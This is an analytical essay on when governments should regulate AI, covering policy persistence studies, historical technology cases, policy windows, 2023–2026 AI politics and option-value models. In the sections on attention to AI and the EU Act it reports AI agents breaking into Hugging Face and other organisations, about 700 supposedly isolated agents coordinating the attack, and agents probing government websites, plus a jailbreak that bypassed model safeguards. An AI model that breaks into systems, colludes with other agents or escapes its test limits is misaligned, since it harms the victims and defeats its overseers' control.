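These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A flaw present in every copy from the start, such as a badly described goal, would survive every check, so the founders would have to solve alignment before they could make their goals last. They would also need protection from rivals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's economic and military powers might set up such an institution together, which seems a long way off. They claim that lock-in would be technically feasible but don't predict that anyone will attempt it. The founders might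 also prefer to allow for change, as most modern constitutions do by including a way to amend them.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that choices made this century could make the long-run future better or worse without determining it completely. This might happen, for example, through AI-run institutions, leaders who greatly extend their own lives, or people who use technology to make their own values permanent.

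Nobody can test these claims before such institutions exist. If the claims are right, the most urgent decisions are about who controls the first very advanced systems and what limits those in control accept. But lock-in can matter to people alive today without lasting millions of years. An arrangement that nobody can change for forty years is effectively permanent for most of the people living under it, and ordinary laws can last that long without AI.

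### What happens after a close vote

In a paper featured in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long ordinary laws last. He followed more than 800 policies that US states had put to close referendums since 1900 and checked whether each was in force decades later.

Freitas-Groff used a regression-discontinuity design, comparing proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would have been misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to pass and to survive. But if one proposal wins 50.1% of the vote and another wins 49.9%, the public supports them about equally, and something as minor as the weather could have swapped the results. If the two groups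 then have very different histories, the result of the vote is probably the cause.

Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the defeated policies were adopted later, mostly within the first few years or decades, after which the gap between the two groups changed little.

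Declining attention best explains Freitas-Groff's data. An issue reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds about a policy once it was in force, or that having a policy in place increased support for it. Many policies are therefore in place, or absent, for reasons largely unrelated to what voters now want.

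The effect was similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies, but somewhat weaker where he expected public interest to grow after the vote. It also seemed weaker for policies that politicians can adjust by degrees, such as taxes. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a milder form.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) seems at first to show the opposite. It uses the same method on 1,640 local referendums about preserving open land, which 1,031 US towns and cities held between 1988 and 2012. Within five years, places that narrowly lost a vote held about 0.47 more referendums than places that narrowly won, and passed about 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Support also rose by roughly 11 percentage points between a narrow defeat and the next attempt, though this finding comes from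 a simpler method that can't show why.

The two studies agree fairly well. Gill and colleagues find that a little over a quarter of the places that lost passed a later measure within five years, which is compatible with Freitas-Groff's figure of nearly 40% in force after a century. Both studies show that a narrow defeat is often reversed, but more often it lasts. On average, the towns that lost never caught up in the money they raised for conservation. Gill and colleagues also can't tell whether a second vote concerned the same land. A town might win funding for another farm after a developer had built on the first one.

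The five-year result matters more than the hundred-year one to someone who expects a short decision window. If an AI safety law fails narrowly and the window closes in five years, its supporters may get only one more attempt. Someone who expects a thirty-year window can count on more chances, but Freitas-Groff's results give reason not to assume that a good proposal will eventually pass on its merits.

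### How much of this applies to AI

Public interest in AI will probably grow as more people use it, so AI laws may persist less than the average referendum result. That would make it easier to revive a failed law or change a bad one.

In an early example from California, a failed AI bill returned within a year in a milder form, much as Freitas-Groff found in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier AI, in September 2024. He also asked for expert advice, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the following June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but demands less of them than SB 1047 would have. Lawmakers can also soften a law after passing it, as the EU did by postponing duties in its AI Act.

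Missed chances to govern AI are also harder to make up for than failed referendums. A state that rejects a tax can adopt it twenty years later with much the same effect, but a limit on training runs might do nothing by then, because developers would need far less compute or would already have released the dangerous model. A law can also stay in force long after it has stopped working, and Freitas-Groff's data show whether a policy was in effect but not whether it still achieved its purpose. Both studies also concern votes inside one country, while a halt to frontier AI would need agreement among rivals.

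### Four histories

Earlier technologies show what happens when a technology changes while people are deciding how to govern it. Bommasani and colleagues use the internet and tobacco to argue that opportunities for good policy don't stay open indefinitely. Two other examples are nuclear weapons, which involved international rivalry, and recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms), where scientists acted early.

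| Case | When people understood the effects | When control was easiest | What late action cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet security | Researchers described the weaknesses by 1976 | Before commercial use spread in the 1990s | Continuing losses from crime and expensive repairs |
| Tobacco | Strong evidence on lung cancer in the 1950s | Before companies organised against the evidence in 1954 | Decades of avoidable illness and death |
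| Nuclear arms | August 1945 | Before the Soviet test of August 1949 | An arms race and five recognised nuclear powers |
| Recombinant DNA | The risks were still uncertain in 1974 | 1974 to 1976, while few laboratories used it | Little, because scientists acted early |

The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976, researchers had documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and had explained why operating systems were so hard to secure. In 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 law, but the weaknesses remained. The internet then passed from a single government project to many companies and users, and its foundations became hard to change.

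Bommasani and colleagues say that these flaws in the internet's design had become "effectively locked in", and cite an estimate that consumers lose between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP each year. That estimate presumably includes many crimes that a safer design would not have prevented. Engineers have also repaired some of the damage, such as by encrypting most web traffic, so lock-in made improvement slow and expensive in this case, but not impossible. Stricter security from the start might also have slowed the growth that made the internet useful. AI developers have an advantage over the internet's designers because they can test a system in isolation and control its release, as long as they don't publish its weights.

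No technical barrier ever prevented governments from regulating tobacco. A large American Cancer Society study in 1954 found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That same year, manufacturers began paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm, although their own research confirmed it. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous.

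In 1998, more than forty years after the early evidence of harm, the four largest US tobacco companies settled lawsuits with state governments, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Later governments could still reduce smoking, and did, but they could not save the people it had already killed. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency. But in both industries the companies know the most about their products' risks, so outsiders may understand those risks later than they need to.

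Governments saw early on, in August 1945, what nuclear weapons could do, but they still missed the best chance to control them. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and would not accept inspections and punishments that it could not veto. Negotiations had stalled by the end of the year.

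The United States had fewer than a dozen nuclear bombs in 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, and Britain, France and China had followed by 1964. When governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the world already had tens of thousands of warheads. The treaty aimed to stop more countries from building them. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. Governments had lost the chance to prevent an arms race, and the world had to live with large arsenals, but they were still able to act later to limit how many countries had nuclear weapons.

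Nuclear history is the closest parallel to a global halt on AI. The four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet nuclear test were long enough to understand the danger and write a plan, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not build trust that quickly. It is unclear whether more time would have helped. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, so the two countries may never have had a real chance of agreement.

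Recombinant DNA went differently. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they knew more about the risks. About 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume with precautions. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that called for stricter laboratory containment for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Early experience was reassuring, and the NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years.

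The scientists acted before they understood the effects, so this case avoided the Collingridge dilemma in much the way Collingridge recommended. The pause delayed some research, but it could be corrected if it proved too cautious. The scientists also had unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many depended on NIH money. The biotechnology industry barely existed, since Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded only two months before the guidelines appeared. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but they already have large commercial interests and compete across borders.

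These four cases are not a representative sample. People remember the internet and tobacco partly because the early warnings proved right, and they tend to forget technologies that drew similar warnings but caused no disaster. The cases can therefore illustrate how society loses the chance to set rules, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Early rules last too

The persistence of policy choices makes both missed decisions and bad early rules more harmful. If laws survive because people stop paying attention to them, a mediocre AI law could last for decades even if few people still supported it. The harm would be especially great if nobody could repeal it.

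The 1966 tobacco warning shows how a weak rule can do lasting harm. Companies had lobbied for a single mild line, and federal law then prevented states from requiring anything stronger on the packet, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Congress did not require a warning that named lung cancer until 1984, twenty years after the Surgeon General's report. Without the first law, stronger labels might have come sooner, because individual states could have tried them.

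The Non-Proliferation Treaty also reflects the circumstances in which governments wrote it. It still recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Many other governments resent this, but changing it would need the consent of the countries that benefit.

The NIH could correct its guidelines much more easily because it had written them itself and could revise them without a new law or treaty. Biologists also had a strong interest in asking it to. The people who wanted to change the tobacco label or the treaty did not have the power to do so.

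## Political attention and the speed of government

Legislators who have the power to change a rule may not use it until the subject becomes urgent to them. The political scientist John Kingdon studied when that happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on his 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem because of a statistic or a crisis. Specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician wants one. Elections, lobbying and public opinion change what leaders are willing to support. When all three come together, they open what Kingdon called a policy window.

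Advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, keep a favoured proposal ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to, so a proposal can be older than the problem it ends up solving. They prepare in advance because a policy window rarely stays open long enough to draft a proposal from scratch. The window closes when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, when they fail to agree and give up, when the news moves on, or when the people who wanted the change leave office. Some windows return on a known schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal, while others depend on a crisis that nobody can predict.

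Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied such crises in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or show that worse harm is possible, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for some 14 years, but it used this window to pass the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. The Act also required tankers to have double hulls, but it gave owners 25 years, until 2015, to retire the last of the old ones.

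A disaster doesn't always create much pressure for new policy. Hurricanes often did more damage than oil spills but created less pressure, which Birkland put down largely to the lack of organised groups campaigning about hurricanes.

### Attention to AI since 2023

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published four months after ChatGPT's release. They asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House had called emergency meetings, and the EU had strengthened its draft AI law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" but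 no new laws.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2025, which he could do without asking Congress.

Washington then turned towards deregulation. In May 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, told lawmakers that the agency would act on AI only after problems had occurred. He argued that by the time regulators worked out what was going on, "it will have changed". A House committee had just considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models, according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*. But opponents of regulation also need political support, and the Senate removed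 the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

Concern returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities made it too dangerous to release to the public. That day, according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, crossed the House floor to speak to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. They quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Few of their colleagues shared their urgency. Some wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others did not want to restrict an industry that Trump wanted to keep free of regulation. Five months later, the bill and dozens of others on AI safety and security had stalled.

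In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

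The Hugging Face attack was a focusing event in most respects. It was sudden, it had an identifiable victim, and it made worse attacks easier to imagine. But the public learned about it in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, and outside investigators published their findings only in late August. The attack also did little visible harm to ordinary people, unlike an oil spill on a beach.

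Even so, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to an AP-NORC poll that September. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to a December Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

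Kingdon's work suggests that an accord like this can close a policy window by making politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. There was little sign of the window closing in the following weeks. The next day, Deutscher (2026) reported in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* that the FTC had begun to look into the two companies. In November, the Democrats won back control of Congress, effective January 2027. By early December, members were circulating bills that would set federal safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, make incident reporting mandatory, or require companies to keep a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

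WPXI reported no clear consensus on which of these ideas could become law or whether a federal law should override state rules. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" because the public is more engaged and several states have already acted. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals are now in place, but political will is still uncertain.

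### Whether the windows come back

Attention to AI rose in 2023, faded and rose again in 2026, so a missed policy window for AI can recur, much as many failed referendum proposals return. But one gap of about three years isn't enough to predict the length of the next. To illustrate why recurrence still matters, suppose that a policy window opens every three years from 2026 and that a law takes two years to work. If the decision window closes in 2033, legislators have two chances to act in time, in 2026 and 2029. If it closes in 2055, they have ten.

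When political attention returns, it may also be less useful because some of the original choices have gone. The signatories of 2023 wanted to stop developers from going beyond GPT-4. Legislators in 2026 could no longer do that, since many companies had built more capable systems and some had published the weights. The legislators could still regulate the next generation of models, and they knew far more about what to ask for.

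### How long the EU took

The EU's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take even when legislators want it. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
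| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The original proposal covered matters such as facial recognition. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and then companies began to release agents that act with little supervision. If the tasks that AI can do doubled in length every seven months, METR's long-run rate, they became nearly fifty times longer between the proposal and the Act's entry into force. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament passed the law "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so regulators may have had no clear power over the Hugging Face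 attack, a break-in that happened during a test.

The EU moved faster to delay its own rules. The Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems in November 2025, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Eight months is quick for EU legislation. A postponement is simpler to write than the duty itself, and the approaching deadline gave legislators a reason to agree.

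Once a law passes, it needs people to enforce it. The Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the Times report in The Indian Express, and the Commission appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel only in June 2026. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the law who resigned from the Commission in 2024, said officials aimed to pass it "and think about implementation later".

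European specialists were already worried about this before enforcement began. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 of them over two rounds in mid-2024, mostly academics, policymakers and think-tank staff. The respondents broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful depends more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. That suggests a government can save time by hiring and training staff while it is still negotiating the text. But the sample was small and included hardly anyone from industry.

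The Act also gives regulators strong powers. They can demand information, bring in outside experts, order a company to fix a model, and block the model across Europe. Fines can reach 7% of annual revenue for the worst breaches. No single official can suspend these powers. Weakening them takes another law, as the postponement did, so opponents have to win a public argument and a vote.

### Eighteen days in June

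The US government acted much faster in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model with extra safeguards for public use, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality that evening. The order gave no details of the government's security concern.

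Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reports that Amazon had found one that seemed to give Fable users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the Commerce Department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address the risks and work with officials on standards for future models.

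The department could act within hours because it relied on powers it already had, or at least claimed to have. Ghaffary and Eastland note that lawyers questioned whether export controls can regulate access to an AI model. Anthropic also ran the models on its own servers, so it could switch them off at once. No order could have done that if the weights had been published. The order dealt with access to two finished models and set no rule for how companies should train or test the next ones.

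It had little lasting effect. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and the officials who imposed them could remove them after private negotiations. Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise this way of governing in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call it "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare such measures to quick fixes in software, which may each solve an immediate problem but make every later change harder as they accumulate, until programmers have to stop and rebuild. They want Congress to create an expert agency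 with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection.

An agency like that would last longer than a letter from the Commerce Department, but Congress would have to create it, and Congress has moved more slowly than the rest of the US government. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that any one of the quicker measures may be better than nothing. A government could also use a temporary order to gain time to pass a law. In June, the order ended after 18 days, and Congress had not passed a law.

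State legislatures have moved at a speed between these extremes. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York has passed a similar law, and Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. These laws are statutes, so a new governor can't cancel them alone, although Congress could override them.

### What happened to earlier deadlines

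A passed deadline counts against a warning that time is running out only if the person who gave the warning said what would be true afterwards. If people have repeatedly made such predictions and been wrong, a new warning deserves less attention.

The six-month pause is the best-known example. Six months was how long the signatories wanted the pause to last, and they did not claim that it would be too late to act after that. Companies continued to train larger models. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, and said that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". By the end of September 2023, the campaign had failed to get a pause, but this did not show whether one had been needed.

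Later events partly undercut the letter's reasoning and partly support it. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Developers went far beyond GPT-4 without convincing outsiders that such confidence was justified. No global catastrophe has followed, so systems a little more capable than GPT-4 were evidently not dangerous enough to cause one. But the signatories also wrote that not even the creators of these systems could reliably predict or control them, and the break-ins during the developers' own tests in 2026 are good evidence for that.

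In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". By the time that period ended in April 2026, California had passed SB 53, whose transparency rules were close to what Anthropic had asked for, but Congress had passed no comparable law. This was roughly what Anthropic had feared when it said that the federal process might be too slow and that states could serve as a backstop.

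In the post, Anthropic also repeated a warning from about a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks in cybersecurity, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, within two to three years, meaning roughly late 2025 to late 2026. Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face both fall in that period, so the cybersecurity forecast has held up well, although neither event tests the forecast about weapons. Anthropic also warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The June order fits that description because it left its concerns unexplained and affected every customer, though Anthropic was its target and is not a neutral judge.

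Nobody can check the claim about the window in the same way, because Anthropic didn't say how anyone would know that it had closed. The company evidently thought it was still open in June 2026, when it urged policymakers in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to engage with these issues "now" and said it expected rapid improvement over the coming months. A critic can fairly object that governments learn nothing from a deadline that moves whenever it arrives. Anthropic could answer that each year of delay removes some options and leaves others, as the commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued about influence. In that case, a date like April 2026 was never a real boundary, and Anthropic would have done better to say which options governments would lose by then.

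On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on the company's website (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the window was open "for now" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He asked for common testing and independent assessment, clear rules for reporting incidents, stronger cybersecurity and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also announced its support for four California bills and said it had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

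The current Congress must end by 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. With no agreement in early December, it will probably miss the deadline. The window could still be open after that, since the next Congress may be more willing to act. The political part of the claim will look too pessimistic if the next Congress passes a strong law in 2027, and more plausible if interest fades and it passes nothing.

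Lehane also made the larger claim that there is "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions responsible for it. A vote in Congress wouldn't show whether this is true, because AI could outpace a regulator the month after a law passes, and a regulator that had fallen behind for years could still catch up. The claim is about a decision window rather than a policy window, but the post uses "window" for both.

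Even a claim with a clear date can be hard to refute. In September 2026, Amodei said that AI agents could become able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. If this hasn't happened by the following March, he won't have been wrong, because he said only that it could happen and gave six months as the earliest date. A forecaster who gave a probability, such as 30% by March 2027, would be easier to hold to account over a series of predictions. Forecasts about a closing window should also specify what is being measured. For example, this forecast could turn out to be false: "After 2029, a developer outside monitored data centres will be able to train a model as capable as Mythos Preview."

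These cases give little evidence that past warnings have failed. But the people who issued those warnings mostly avoided saying what would count as failure, so the cases give just as little evidence that such warnings have a good record.

### Who gains from urgency

Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that would be subject to the rules they ask for, and critics suspect a commercial motive. In September 2026, after Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his reason: "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company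 Cohere, similarly said that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

The mechanism is plausible. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford auditors, lawyers and safety teams whose cost would ruin a new competitor. A company that warns its product is dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

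These motives are a reason to check the claims about danger, but the claims can still be true. Many signatories of the 2023 letter were academics with no AI company to protect. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. Lawmakers who distrust OpenAI can rely on that evidence without taking the company's word.

Companies that oppose regulation have interests too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, and intense corporate lobbying was one of the obstacles to Trahan's bill. If self-interest were reason enough to dismiss companies' arguments for haste, it would also be reason enough to dismiss their arguments for waiting. The tobacco companies' campaign shows that an industry's reassurances can deserve suspicion too.

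The critics' point is a stronger objection to the details of a law than to the need for one. A company may be right that time is short and still propose rules that suit it. Lehane says that OpenAI's proposals would apply only to the few well-resourced frontier laboratories and would exempt startups, which partly answers Ferguson. Legislators can test such assurances by asking who would pay the evaluators, what a new entrant would have to do once it reached the frontier, and which state laws the bill would cancel. These questions can be asked quickly, but legislators in a hurry may be tempted to skip them, and a clause that protects the largest companies could last as long as the weak tobacco label did.

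## Weighing action now against waiting to learn

Governments facing the evidence dilemma can act now or wait to learn more, and either choice may be hard to undo. Economists began studying this kind of choice in the 1970s by asking whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore. Their work explains when the chance to learn more is a good reason to wait.

### The value of keeping an option open

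*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land whose future value to the public is uncertain. The owner can preserve the land now and build on it later, but can't undo building. If the owner will soon know more, preserving the land has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because it allows a better-informed decision. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in 1974.

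Suppose that a dam would be worth £60 million in the future. The valley it would flood might be worth £100 million or nothing, with equal probability, so its average value is £50 million. An official who compares the averages builds the dam and gets £60 million. An official who waits to learn the valley's value keeps it if it is worth £100 million and builds the dam if it is worth nothing, for an average of £80 million. The option value is the difference:

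**option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing now = 80 − 60 = £20 million**

The official should therefore build at once only if having the dam sooner is worth more than £20 million. Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. But it is zero if the official learns nothing by waiting. Fisher admits that he, like generations of other analysts, had sometimes used averages and ignored option value.

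This argument can favour either caution about AI or delay in regulating it, depending on which step is harder to undo. Option value is a reason for a developer to withhold the weights of a model that might be dangerous, because publishing them is irreversible. It is also a reason to delay a law that would make chip manufacturers rebuild their factories, because they couldn't recover the money if the law were repealed. The OECD makes the general point that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents.

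The day after the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation, Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* for delaying comprehensive AI laws. The technology kept changing, so he did not know whether legislators should regulate models, whole systems or the companies that build them. He feared that a mistake could "calcify misguided barriers". He still opposed the ban, and supported transparency rules that would be useful however the technology developed.

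### A two-period model

Most decisions about AI involve both kinds of irreversibility. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how they compare. In the model, a government can pass a rule now or wait until everyone knows whether AI is dangerous. The rule prevents the loss if it is in place in time.

- *p* is the chance that AI proves dangerous without the rule.
- *L* is the loss if it does.
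- *c*1 is the rule's cost before the truth is known.
- *c*2 is its cost afterwards.
- *r* is the chance that the government repeals the rule if it proves unnecessary.
- *h* is the chance that the window closes before the truth is known.

A government that acts now pays *c*1 at once. It also pays *c*2 later if the danger is real, or if the danger is not real but the rule survives anyway. A government that waits pays nothing if AI is safe. If AI is dangerous, it suffers the loss *L* if the window has closed, and otherwise passes the rule and pays *c*2. Acting now has the lower expected cost when:

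***c*1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*c*2 < *p* × *h* × (*L* − *c*2)**

The left side is the expected waste from acting early. The right side is the expected saving, which comes only from cases where AI is dangerous and the government would have been too late.

Let *p* = 10%, *L* = 100, *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 5 and *r* = 50%. The left side is then 3.25 and the right side is 9.5*h*, so the government should act now if *h* is above about 0.34. If learning the truth takes two years, this threshold corresponds to a 19% chance each year that the window closes.

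| Chance of danger | Loss | Chance of repeal | Act now if *h* is above | Yearly chance of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0% | 0.58 | 35% |
| 10% | 100 | 50% | 0.34 | 19% |
| 10% | 100 | 100% | 0.11 | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | Never | None is high enough |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 0.35 | 19% |

When the chance of danger is 1% and the loss is 100, the government should wait even if the window is certain to close. Acting early would save 0.95 on average, which is less than the rule costs before anyone knows whether the danger is real. A 1% chance of a loss ten times as large leads to almost the same decision as a 10% chance of the smaller loss.

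The length of the window therefore isn't enough to decide whether to act now or wait. Suppose one minister thinks AI has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the window has a 50% chance of closing before anyone knows whether it is. Another puts both chances at 20%. With the costs above and a 50% chance of repeal, the first minister should wait and the second should act now, even though the first thinks the window is more likely to close too soon.

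A rule that is easy to repeal is also worth passing on weaker evidence. If unneeded AI rules last as long as many of the referendum results Freitas-Groff studied, *r* is low, so the government needs a stronger reason to act early.

The threshold for *h* also depends on the assumption that the rule works. If the rule prevented the loss only half the time, whether the government passed it early or late, the threshold would rise from 0.34 to 0.72. A national law might be no more effective than that against a danger that could come from any country.

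Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *h*. Bommasani and colleagues say that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. The estimate of *h* should assume that AI is dangerous, because if AI is safe, it does no harm when the window closes. That assumption could make *h* higher than a general forecast suggests. For example, if AI is dangerous because it improves very quickly, the same speed could close the window sooner.

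But a government doesn't need exact values to use the model. With the same costs and a 50% chance of repeal, it should act now if *p* is above 29% when *h* is 10%, above 7% when *h* is 50%, and above 3.6% when the window is certain to close. Two people who disagree about both *p* and *h* may still agree on whether to act now.

### Learning with time

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a fuller model of how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make four main assumptions:

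- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- If there is a disaster, the harm grows in proportion to the technology's capability.
- Some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back after a disaster.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how many industries use the technology.

Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm. Each year without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one, so more industries can safely follow.

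In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, it takes about 40 years for every industry to adopt it.

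If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement can make it best to delay full adoption, partly because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster. Also, when future gains are very large, avoiding a disaster matters more than losing a few years to delay. By the model's formula, faster improvement would lead the first industries to adopt after about 9 years instead of 18, but the industries with the greatest potential for harm would wait longer. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement makes it best for all industries to adopt sooner.

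Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. They also warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are extremely uncertain.
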